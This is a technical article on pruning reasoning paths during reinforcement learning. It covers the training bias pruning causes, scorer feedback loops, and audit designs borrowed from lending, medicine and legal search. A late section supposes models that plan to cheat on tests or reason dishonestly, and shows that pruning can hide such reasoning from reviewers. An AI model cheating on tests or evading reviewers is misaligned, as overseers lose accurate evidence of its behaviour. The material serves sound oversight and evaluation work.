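A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes all the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

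Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Paths A and B would end correctly and the other six would fail. A scorer stops B and three of the failures part-way, with a value estimate of 0.1 for each. The advantages depend on what the algorithm does with the stopped paths:

| Treatment of stopped paths | A | B | Three finished failures | Three stopped failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stopped | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
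| Scored as failures | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Dropped | +1.73 | – | −0.58 | – |
| Given their value estimate | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Scoring stopped paths as failures trains the model against B. The original GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens within each path, so if B stops after a quarter of its length, each of its tokens gets four times the weight it would have had in the full path. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids this by averaging over all the tokens in the group.

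If the stopped paths are dropped, training reinforces A but not B, so paths like B become rarer relative to paths like A. This happens even though the model is not trained directly against B.

When a stopped path's value estimate is used as its reward, the path gets a positive advantage only if the estimate exceeds the average reward of the finished paths, here 0.25. That will seldom happen, because the system stops paths with low estimates. If B's true completion value is 0.1, its negative advantage is right on average, since nine in ten such paths fail. But if the true value is 0.5, the scorer has underestimated B, and training wrongly makes the model less likely to produce similar paths.

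The outcome of a single finished path can also be misleading. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) cut correct attempts off near the end of their reasoning and had the model continue them again. It concludes that some short correct attempts were guesses based on inconclusive reasoning. An accurate completion value would be a better reward for these attempts than the original outcome.

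The treatments differ again if B is the only success in the group. Scoring the stopped paths as failures, or dropping them, leaves only zeros, so the model learns nothing. Using value estimates gives each of the four stopped paths a reward of 0.1 and each of the four finished failures 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation then gives every stopped path an advantage of +1 and every finished failure −1, even though three of the stopped paths would also have failed.

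### Finishing some stopped paths at random

A system can remove the bias by letting a random share of the paths marked for pruning run to the end and giving those paths extra weight in training. If each marked path has a one-in-four chance of being allowed to finish, each one that finishes counts four times.

In a simplified calculation, each path contributes its reward minus a fixed baseline of 0.25. If B always finished, it would contribute 0.75. With random completion, it contributes 3 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which still averages 0.75. But its contribution now varies, with a standard deviation of 1.3, which would rise to 2.25 if B had a one-in-ten chance of finishing. Noisier updates can make training slower or unstable.

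GRPO's baseline complicates this because it must be estimated from the same incomplete group. If B finishes and is counted four times, the estimated group mean rises to 5/8, and B contributes 4 × (1 − 5/8) = 1.5. B finishes a quarter of the time, so its contribution averages only 0.375. Leaving each path out of its own baseline fixes this error, but dividing by an estimated standard deviation would still introduce some bias.

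Sang and colleagues apply this kind of weighting to the tokens used in each update. They prove that it preserves the average update if every token has some chance of being included. Always cutting off the end of a path breaks that condition, and weighting can't make up for tokens that are never included. Their method saves computation in the update but not in generation.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, weight whole paths and problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 36.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.4% for ordinary GRPO and 31.6% for a method that discards paths without weighting. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, since a correction that only restores GRPO's average update would not be expected to score three points higher than GRPO. Their method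 also skips many problems, and another method that skips problems without weighting reached 35.1%.

Zhu and colleagues discard paths only after generating them in full, so they know every reward. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reduces generation by stopping paths at random and weighting the tokens that remain, but its model learns from a teacher's feedback on each token and needs no final answer. Neither study tests the correction when a scorer stops paths during generation and the reward depends only on the final answer.

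### What happened when researchers pruned during training

Four recent training methods stop reasoning paths before they finish. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores the stopped paths as failures. *Prune as You Generate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops them. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) replaces their rewards with predicted outcomes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trains coding agents entirely on scored prefixes.

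| Method | Saving | Result | Result with full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 | 22% of generated tokens | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model, six benchmarks | 1.6 times faster | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Gill and colleagues, cautious setting | 10% of computation | 35.6% | 35.0% |
| Gill and colleagues, aggressive setting | 63% of computation | 28.3% | 35.0% |
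| *Before the Rollout Ends* | 53% of generated tokens | 51.6% | 49.7% |

Li and colleagues stop a path when the model has repeatedly chosen tokens well below its most probable one and a second network, the critic, predicts a low reward. About a quarter of paths stop this way and get a reward of −1. They use an older algorithm, PPO, which compares each path with the critic's prediction instead of with a group. Stopping and penalising the same share of paths at random gave 42.4% accuracy on AIME 2024, about three points below training on full attempts, so it matters where the paths stop.

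They also let stopped paths continue, without training on the extra text, to see how many would have been correct. They report 2.7%, but describe it both as a share of correct paths and as a share of all paths. The false-prune rate is 2.7% if the figure is a share of correct paths, but 5.4% if it is a share of all paths and half of those would have been correct.

In this experiment, the model trained with pruning produced reasoning paths about as long as those of a model trained on full attempts when it was allowed to finish them. Its token choices also stayed more varied during training, but this does not show whether it kept a wider range of correct solutions.

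Xu and colleagues start 16 paths per problem and prune half of them at 512 tokens. They want an even mix of right and wrong survivors, because rewards then vary most and the model has more to learn from. Weighting the survivors to remove bias would undo this mix, and their algorithm doesn't do it. Their formula, as printed, makes paths that are likely to succeed less likely to survive, even on problems where few paths succeed. But with one model, 40% of survivors were correct, compared with 32% under random pruning, so their code may use a different rule.

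Their results are the most direct evidence on the range of problems solved. They measured coverage on three small competition sets, with 16 attempts per problem. Across four models trained with GRPO, pruning during training raised coverage in 10 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. But the numbers are small. The 4-billion-parameter model solved five more problems out of 100, and these account for its whole average gain. On the three larger benchmarks, which measured average accuracy, it scored 47.3% both with and without pruning. Random pruning appears to have scored 45.9% on the same benchmarks, although the paper labels them differently.

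Gill and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter customer service agent. Their scorer compares an unfinished attempt with finished successes and failures on the same task. It stops the attempt when it predicts either outcome with high confidence, and training then uses that prediction as the reward. Settings that saved more computation generally scored lower. One saved 47% of the computation and scored 31.9%, keeping 78% of the improvement from ordinary training. Forcing four of the 16 attempts to finish made no clear difference at the one threshold tested both ways (32.2% with forcing and 32.8% without).

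The paper takes the similar rewards during training as a sign that predicted outcomes do not bias learning. But those rewards appear to include the predictions, so a scorer that overrated some attempts would also raise the rewards. Scores on separate test tasks are better evidence, and they fell in five of the six settings, though often by less than the variation between runs.

### Attempts that run too long

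A length limit also prunes reasoning paths, based only on their length. Training systems usually count an attempt that reaches the limit as wrong. *DAPO* warns that this can penalise sound reasoning for its length, and tests two alternatives on a 32-billion-parameter model.

The first, overlong filtering, leaves these attempts out of the update. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The second applies no penalty to attempts of up to 16,384 tokens, then increases the penalty steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens. Adding this after another change raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the techniques added before it.

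The gradual penalty can still train the model against a correct path. *DAPO* gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and its length penalty takes 0.5 off the reward for an attempt of 18,432 tokens, so a correct attempt of that length gets 0.5. If the other seven attempts in the group are short, with six correct and one wrong, the group's mean reward is 0.69. The long correct attempt gets a negative advantage because its reward is below that mean.

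Models adapt to a token limit. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of attempts at the start of training and fewer later. *PAEC* acknowledges that a higher limit might help models that need longer reasoning, but does not test this.

Filtering helps less when the token limit is high. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, found clear benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 20,000, most of the attempts that filtering removed were unproductive, and the model's responses became longer than without filtering.

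*Cliff* (2026) offers an explanation for the longer responses. It shows that GRPO pushes a model towards longer attempts only when the correct attempts in a group are longer than the wrong ones. If correct attempts average 12,000 tokens and wrong ones 20,000, GRPO favours shorter attempts. If a filter then removes the longest attempts and the remaining wrong ones average 11,000 tokens, GRPO favours longer attempts. *Cliff* also found that its own training method was stable only when it counted overlong attempts as entirely wrong.

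The same mechanism may explain conflicting results from training only on short attempts. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) generated 24 attempts per problem, trained on the eight shortest, and matched GRPO's accuracy on hard problems. A version that kept more attempts on harder problems removed 47–60% of the length that GRPO had added. But when *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on the eight shortest of 16 attempts, their responses grew longer. The paper suggests this happened because the models no longer learned from long failures.

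### How the scorer and the model can reinforce each other

During training, the scorer affects what the model learns to write, and the model's paths become the data for retraining the scorer. Suppose a scorer gives one kind of path a 5% chance of success when the true figure is 50%. The model writes 100 such paths, and the system stops 90 and lets a random ten finish, of which five succeed. What the scorer learns next depends on its training data:

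| Data used to retrain the scorer | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| The ten finished paths | 50% |
| All 100 paths, with stopped ones labelled as failures | 5% |
| Finished paths only, if the system had stopped all 100 | No data |

In the second case, the new data seem to confirm the original mistake, and in the third, nothing can correct it. The model also learns to write fewer paths of this kind, so even a scorer that learns from finished paths has less and less data about them. GRPO does not counteract this decline, because it gives all correct answers in a group the same advantage regardless of how the model divides its probability among them (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, 2026).

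Parts of this loop exist in current methods. Li and colleagues' critic learns from the −1 that stopped paths receive, which should lower its predictions for similar paths and make further stops more likely, although the method adjusts its threshold to keep the overall stopping rate near a quarter. Xu and colleagues retrain their scorer only on surviving paths, but every path has some chance of surviving. Zhu and colleagues found a similar issue when skipping whole training problems. A skipped problem produces no new results, so its old score could keep it out indefinitely. They therefore skip low-scoring problems only with some probability.

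We can still only infer whether the full loop causes serious harm, because none of these experiments tracked how often a model used a particular correct method as training progressed. Xu and colleagues' coverage results show no sign of general narrowing, but a model can lose a method and still solve the same problems another way.

The false-prune rate could fall even as the loop trains correct methods out of the model, because the model would write fewer of the correct paths that its scorer rejects. A developer could check for this by training a second model without pruning and comparing how often the two models use each method. Finishing a random share of stopped paths would also help, but only if the developer started before the correct ones became rare.

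## How overseers can audit discarded paths

Overseers can see what a pruning rule discards if a random share of the paths it would stop are allowed to finish, which can also reduce bias in training. Otherwise, nobody learns whether a pruned path would have ended correctly. A system with 9,000 correct paths may have pruned 100 others that would have succeeded, or 10,000, and its ordinary records would look the same either way. Developers can test a rule in advance on paths that all run to the end, but the results may not hold once the model, the scorer or the users' problems change.

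### The same gap in lending, medicine and law

Lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender might assume that all of them would have defaulted, which treats every rejection as correct. Or it might label them with a model trained on past borrowers, which extends that model's mistakes to the rejected applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful method and still concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve scoring models.

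Ignoring rejected applicants can make a loan-scoring model look much safer than it is. In one simulation, tests on past borrowers suggested that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the rate was 21% when the model was applied to all new applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues also had data on 1,967 loans that Monedo, a lender operating in Spain, had approved at random. Of these, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved after its usual screening. Screening cannot explain the whole difference. Monedo rejected 18,047 applicants, and even if all of them had defaulted, the default rate across all applicants would have been 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because Monedo made those loans at a different time. An audit of pruned paths should therefore draw its sample from the same stream of paths and the same period as the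 decisions it measures.

Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. Patients with an abnormal scan usually have a biopsy, which shows whether they have the disease, but few patients with a normal scan do. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
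|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. If the biopsied patients in each row are typical of that row, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cases among all patients, or 57%. The share of cases detected corresponds to success recall. The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If the biopsies in the second row had found one case instead of five, the estimate would have been 87%, and with none, 100%.

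In large lawsuits, software helps lawyers decide which documents to leave unread. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the unreviewed documents. Even when elusion is low, the search may have missed many relevant documents. Similarly, a model may have discarded many correct paths even if they are a small share of the paths it pruned.

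O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested elusion samples on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit. Estimates of recall based on the elusion sample alone were inconsistent and improbably high. They don't account for errors by the original reviewers, who may have marked relevant documents as irrelevant. It is sounder to also sample the documents those reviewers read, and to have a new reviewer judge the whole sample without knowing the earlier decisions. Two of the study's authors developed one of the two search tools it compared, but this criticism of elusion samples applies to both tools.

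### Setting up an audit

These methods suggest the following procedure for pruned paths:

1. At each check, record the prefix, its score, the threshold, the token limit and the versions of the model and scorer.
2. When the system marks a path for pruning, decide at random whether to audit it, and record the probability of selection.
3. Let the selected paths run to the end with the settings they would have had without pruning.
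4. Grade their answers in the same way as those of the surviving paths.
5. Count each correct audited path as one divided by its probability of selection.

If K surviving paths are correct, the estimates are

lost successes = Σ y(i)/π(i), and success recall = K / (K + lost successes),

where y(i) is 1 if audited path i ends correctly and 0 otherwise, and π(i) is its probability of selection.

When the system decides to prune a path, it should choose at random whether to audit it, before anyone can know how the path will end. If staff chose later from saved prefixes, they might favour the ones that looked interesting. The audit also has to cover paths deleted for reasons other than a low score, such as a lack of memory. An audited path's answer should stay out of the vote, so that the audit doesn't change the results it is measuring.

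### What 12 correct paths imply

Suppose a system keeps 9,000 paths that end correctly and prunes 100,000 paths. Overseers audit 1,000 of the pruned paths, choosing each with a probability of 1%, and find that 12 end correctly. Each of the 12 represents 100 pruned paths, so the system has lost about 1,200 correct paths. Success recall is therefore about 9,000 out of 10,200, or 88%.

The 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. With 95% confidence, between 0.62% and 2.09% of the pruned paths would have ended correctly. That means between 620 and 2,090 lost successes, and a recall of roughly 81% to 94%. The range depends on the size of the audit and on how many successes the system kept:

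| Successes kept | Paths audited | Correct | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 88% | 81–94% |
| 9,000 | 4,000 | 48 | 88% | 85–91% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 96–100% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 12 | 43% | 30–59% |

Reports often describe a random sample of 1,000 as having a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that such figures wrongly suggest that the estimate of recall is equally precise. In the last row, the range extends 13 to 16 points either side of the estimate.

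Auditing 1% of the pruned paths by running them to the end uses about 1% of the tokens that pruning saves. The ranges assume that the audited paths are independent, but several paths from one problem provide less evidence than the same number from different problems.

This audit also cannot measure coverage. If the system prunes 56 of 64 paths on a problem, finishing one of the 56 seldom shows whether any of the others was correct. To measure lost problems, overseers have to choose problems at random and finish every pruned path on each one. At 56 pruned paths per problem, finishing 1,000 paths would cover only about 18 problems.

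### Auditing some paths more often

Overseers can get a more precise estimate by auditing more of the paths that scored just below the threshold, where successes are likely to be more common. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 pruned paths are in this group, and 8% of the group would have been correct, compared with 0.44% of the other 90,000. The total is then about 1,200 lost successes. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate would be from that total.

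| How the 1,000 audits are divided | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Same probability for every path | 344 |
| 300 near the threshold, 700 elsewhere | 275 |
| 900 near the threshold, 100 elsewhere | 605 |

The second plan is as precise as auditing nearly 1,600 paths with equal probability. Its paths near the threshold have a 3% chance of selection and count as 33 each, while the others count as about 129. The third plan samples too few paths far below the threshold. Each correct path found there counts as 900, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 900.

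Auditors also need to sample unusual paths at a higher rate. Suppose the system prunes 2,000 paths of an unusual type, and 10% of them would have been correct. If auditors finish 1% of these, or about 20, there is a 12% chance that none is correct. If they finish 300, they will find about 30 correct ones, enough to show that the system is losing roughly 200 correct paths. Auditors can target only types they have already defined, so they should give every pruned path some chance of being selected.

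### One continuation or several

Each audited path is completed only once, so it may reach a correct answer by luck. Even so, for measuring recall, continuing 1,000 prefixes once each is at least as good as continuing 125 prefixes eight times each. It is much better if completion values vary widely between prefixes, because eight continuations of the same prefix then give mostly the same information.

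Overseers can find out why the system lost a success by continuing the same prefix repeatedly. For each of the 12 correct paths, they could continue the original prefix another 20 times. If about one continuation in 100 succeeds, the first success was lucky and the low score was reasonable. If 12 of the 20 succeed, the scorer badly underrated the prefix. They should leave the first continuation out of this count, because they selected the prefix on the basis that this continuation succeeded.

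### Grading without an answer key

A program can grade many mathematics and coding answers, but open research questions usually have no answer key, so graders make mistakes. Accepting wrong answers is especially harmful because so few audited paths are correct. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, the 988 wrong paths in the example add about 10 false successes to the 12 real ones. The estimate of lost successes then rises to nearly 2,200, and estimated recall falls from 88% to about 80%. Rejecting correct answers does less damage. If the grader misses 20% of them among both kept and audited paths, the errors cancel and the recall estimate stays the same.

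The first error takes fairly little work to correct, since experts have to recheck only the 22 or so accepted answers. Overseers should not use the most common answer among the surviving paths as the answer key, because the audit would then mark a correct minority answer as wrong and miss the paths that pruning is most likely to lose.

Graders also shouldn't know which paths the system pruned. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, lists a similar problem in legal search, where reviewers become biased if they know that every document they review was originally judged irrelevant. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look more accurate than it is. Similarly, grading surviving paths carefully and discarded ones hastily would overstate recall.

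A court order shows how to combine these safeguards. In an antitrust case about chicken producers, the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), required a mixed sample of 3,000 documents from each search that used software to exclude documents:

| Sample | Documents in the lawsuit | Equivalent for reasoning paths |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Reviewed and marked relevant | Finished and marked correct |
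| 500 | Reviewed and marked irrelevant | Finished and marked wrong |
| 2,000 | Excluded by software without human review | Pruned |

An expert judges all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. The estimate of recall then accounts for mistakes by both the reviewers and the software.

### Checking the results continuously

Overseers will want to track recall during the audit, but checking estimates of it repeatedly can mislead them. Lewis and colleagues analyse a common rule that ends a document search the first time its estimated recall reaches a target. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of 10 relevant documents, the true recall when the search stops averages only about 45%.

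Overseers can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence, to test whether recall has fallen below 90%. With 9,000 kept successes and 100,000 pruned paths, recall is below 90% if more than 1,000 of the pruned paths, or 1%, are correct. Overseers can start a running product at 1, multiply it by 2 for each correct audited path and by 0.98/0.99 for each wrong one, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If 1% or less of the pruned paths are correct, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the audit continues. An alarm typically takes about 770 audited paths if the share rises to 2%, and about 270 if it rises to 3%. If an audit finds 12 correct paths in 1,000, the estimated recall is 88%, but the product is only 0.18, so the result is not evidence that recall has fallen below 90%.

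*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to auditors who choose each group of cases after seeing earlier results. Its e-process tests whether every group above a certain size meets a minimum standard, and sometimes reaches a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Auditors could use it to search for a type of path that a pruning rule handles badly. A sample chosen this way cannot measure average recall, so it should supplement the random audit. A pass is also weak evidence that every group meets the standard if the auditors were unlikely to find a failing one.

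### Who should hold the results

Large clinical trials usually have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the sponsor. The committee sees the interim results for each treatment, but the people running the trial generally do not, because the results might influence how they recruit or treat patients. The committee follows a written plan and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

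A similar board could oversee pruning. It would control the random selection, withhold individual results from developers, and report recall to them overall and for each type of path. It would also decide in advance how low recall can fall before someone has to review the rule. Developers who could see the audited paths might adjust the threshold until those paths passed, without improving it for others. O'Halloran and colleagues note that the focus on high recall and precision in legal search has encouraged people to game the measures. Developers still need examples of lost successes to improve the scorer, so the board could release old audit paths once it has drawn a new sample.

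Legal search offers a more open arrangement. The Illinois court let the party that conducted the search draw and judge the sample, but required it to share the results with its opponent and a special master, an expert appointed to help the court. The results include a table of all the judgments, the recall estimate, and copies of the relevant documents that the search had missed, except those that were legally privileged. The special master settles any disagreement between the parties about whether the search is complete.

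Under the court's order, a recall of 70–80% is consistent with an adequate search but not decisive. It also matters whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. A pruning board could judge the 12 correct paths the same way, giving most weight to any that was the only solution to its problem or the only one to use a particular method.

### Reading only the paths that survive

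People also read models' reasoning to look for mistakes, deception or plans to break rules. If the system deletes pruned paths, these reviewers see only the paths the scorer kept. Suppose 20% of paths include a plan to cheat on a test, and the scorer keeps such paths a quarter as often as others. Only about 6% of the surviving paths would then contain such a plan, and a reviewer would greatly underestimate how often the model produces them. If the scorer penalises words that express doubt, reviewers will similarly overestimate the model's certainty.

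Pruning can make bad reasoning look more common than it is if the scorer favours confident but dishonest paths. Reviewers can't correct for this distortion without knowing what the system discarded. They can read a random sample of all prefixes, saved just before a check, and compare those that passed with those that didn't. This takes storage and reading time but no further generation, since the model has already written the prefixes. For agents, the system should also log actions, because an agent may have sent a message or changed a file before the system stopped it.

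### Capability tests that stop early

Stopping runs early can also hide a model's capabilities. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a capability with a low success rate may still be usable if someone can afford repeated attempts. At $10 per attempt, a 1% success rate means an average cost of $1,000 per success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

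*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens agent tests by predicting how each run will end. It trains one classifier to recognise likely successes and another likely failures, using other agents' runs on the same benchmark. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, this saved 26% of steps and changed an agent's score by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

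The success classifier was unreliable on the other two benchmarks, so Shi and colleagues ranked agents there using only the failure classifier. Mistakes could then only lower the scores:

| Benchmark | Runs stopped | Stopped runs that would have succeeded | Average change in score | Change for the three top-ranked agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 19.3% | 10.6% | −2.0 points | −1.2 to −4.6 |
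| Toolathlon (tool use) | 27.6% | 3.4% | −0.9 points | −1.2 to −2.2 |

The TerminalBench classifier had not been trained on runs by the underlying model it was judging. Strong agents lost more successes on average, partly because they had more to lose. The method still preserved most of the ranking, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the early and full results, so it is useful while developers are improving an agent. Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for final scores, and full runs seem even more important when testing for dangerous capabilities. If no earlier agent has solved a task, every training example for it is a failure, so the classifier may mistake the first success for another failure.

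AISI's own tool, optstop, reduces the number of repeated runs without changing the individual runs. It normally stops testing once the estimated success rate is precise enough, for example when its 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine tests, the tool cut the number of planned trials by 57–97%, with little change in the scores.

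A narrow interval can mislead when successes are rare, because a model that has failed every time so far may still succeed occasionally. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. A 5-point limit then requires an interval less than 1 point wide.

None of the nine main tests triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Testing stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard, giving an estimate of 2.7%, and after 910 trials with it, giving an estimate of 0.8%. If trials are independent, a model with a 0.65% success rate would fail all 120 trials 46% of the time, but all 910 only about 0.3% of the time.

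The simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger the default safeguard, so testing could still stop after 120 trials. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first using the tool in shadow mode, in which every trial runs as planned and the tool only reports when it would have stopped.
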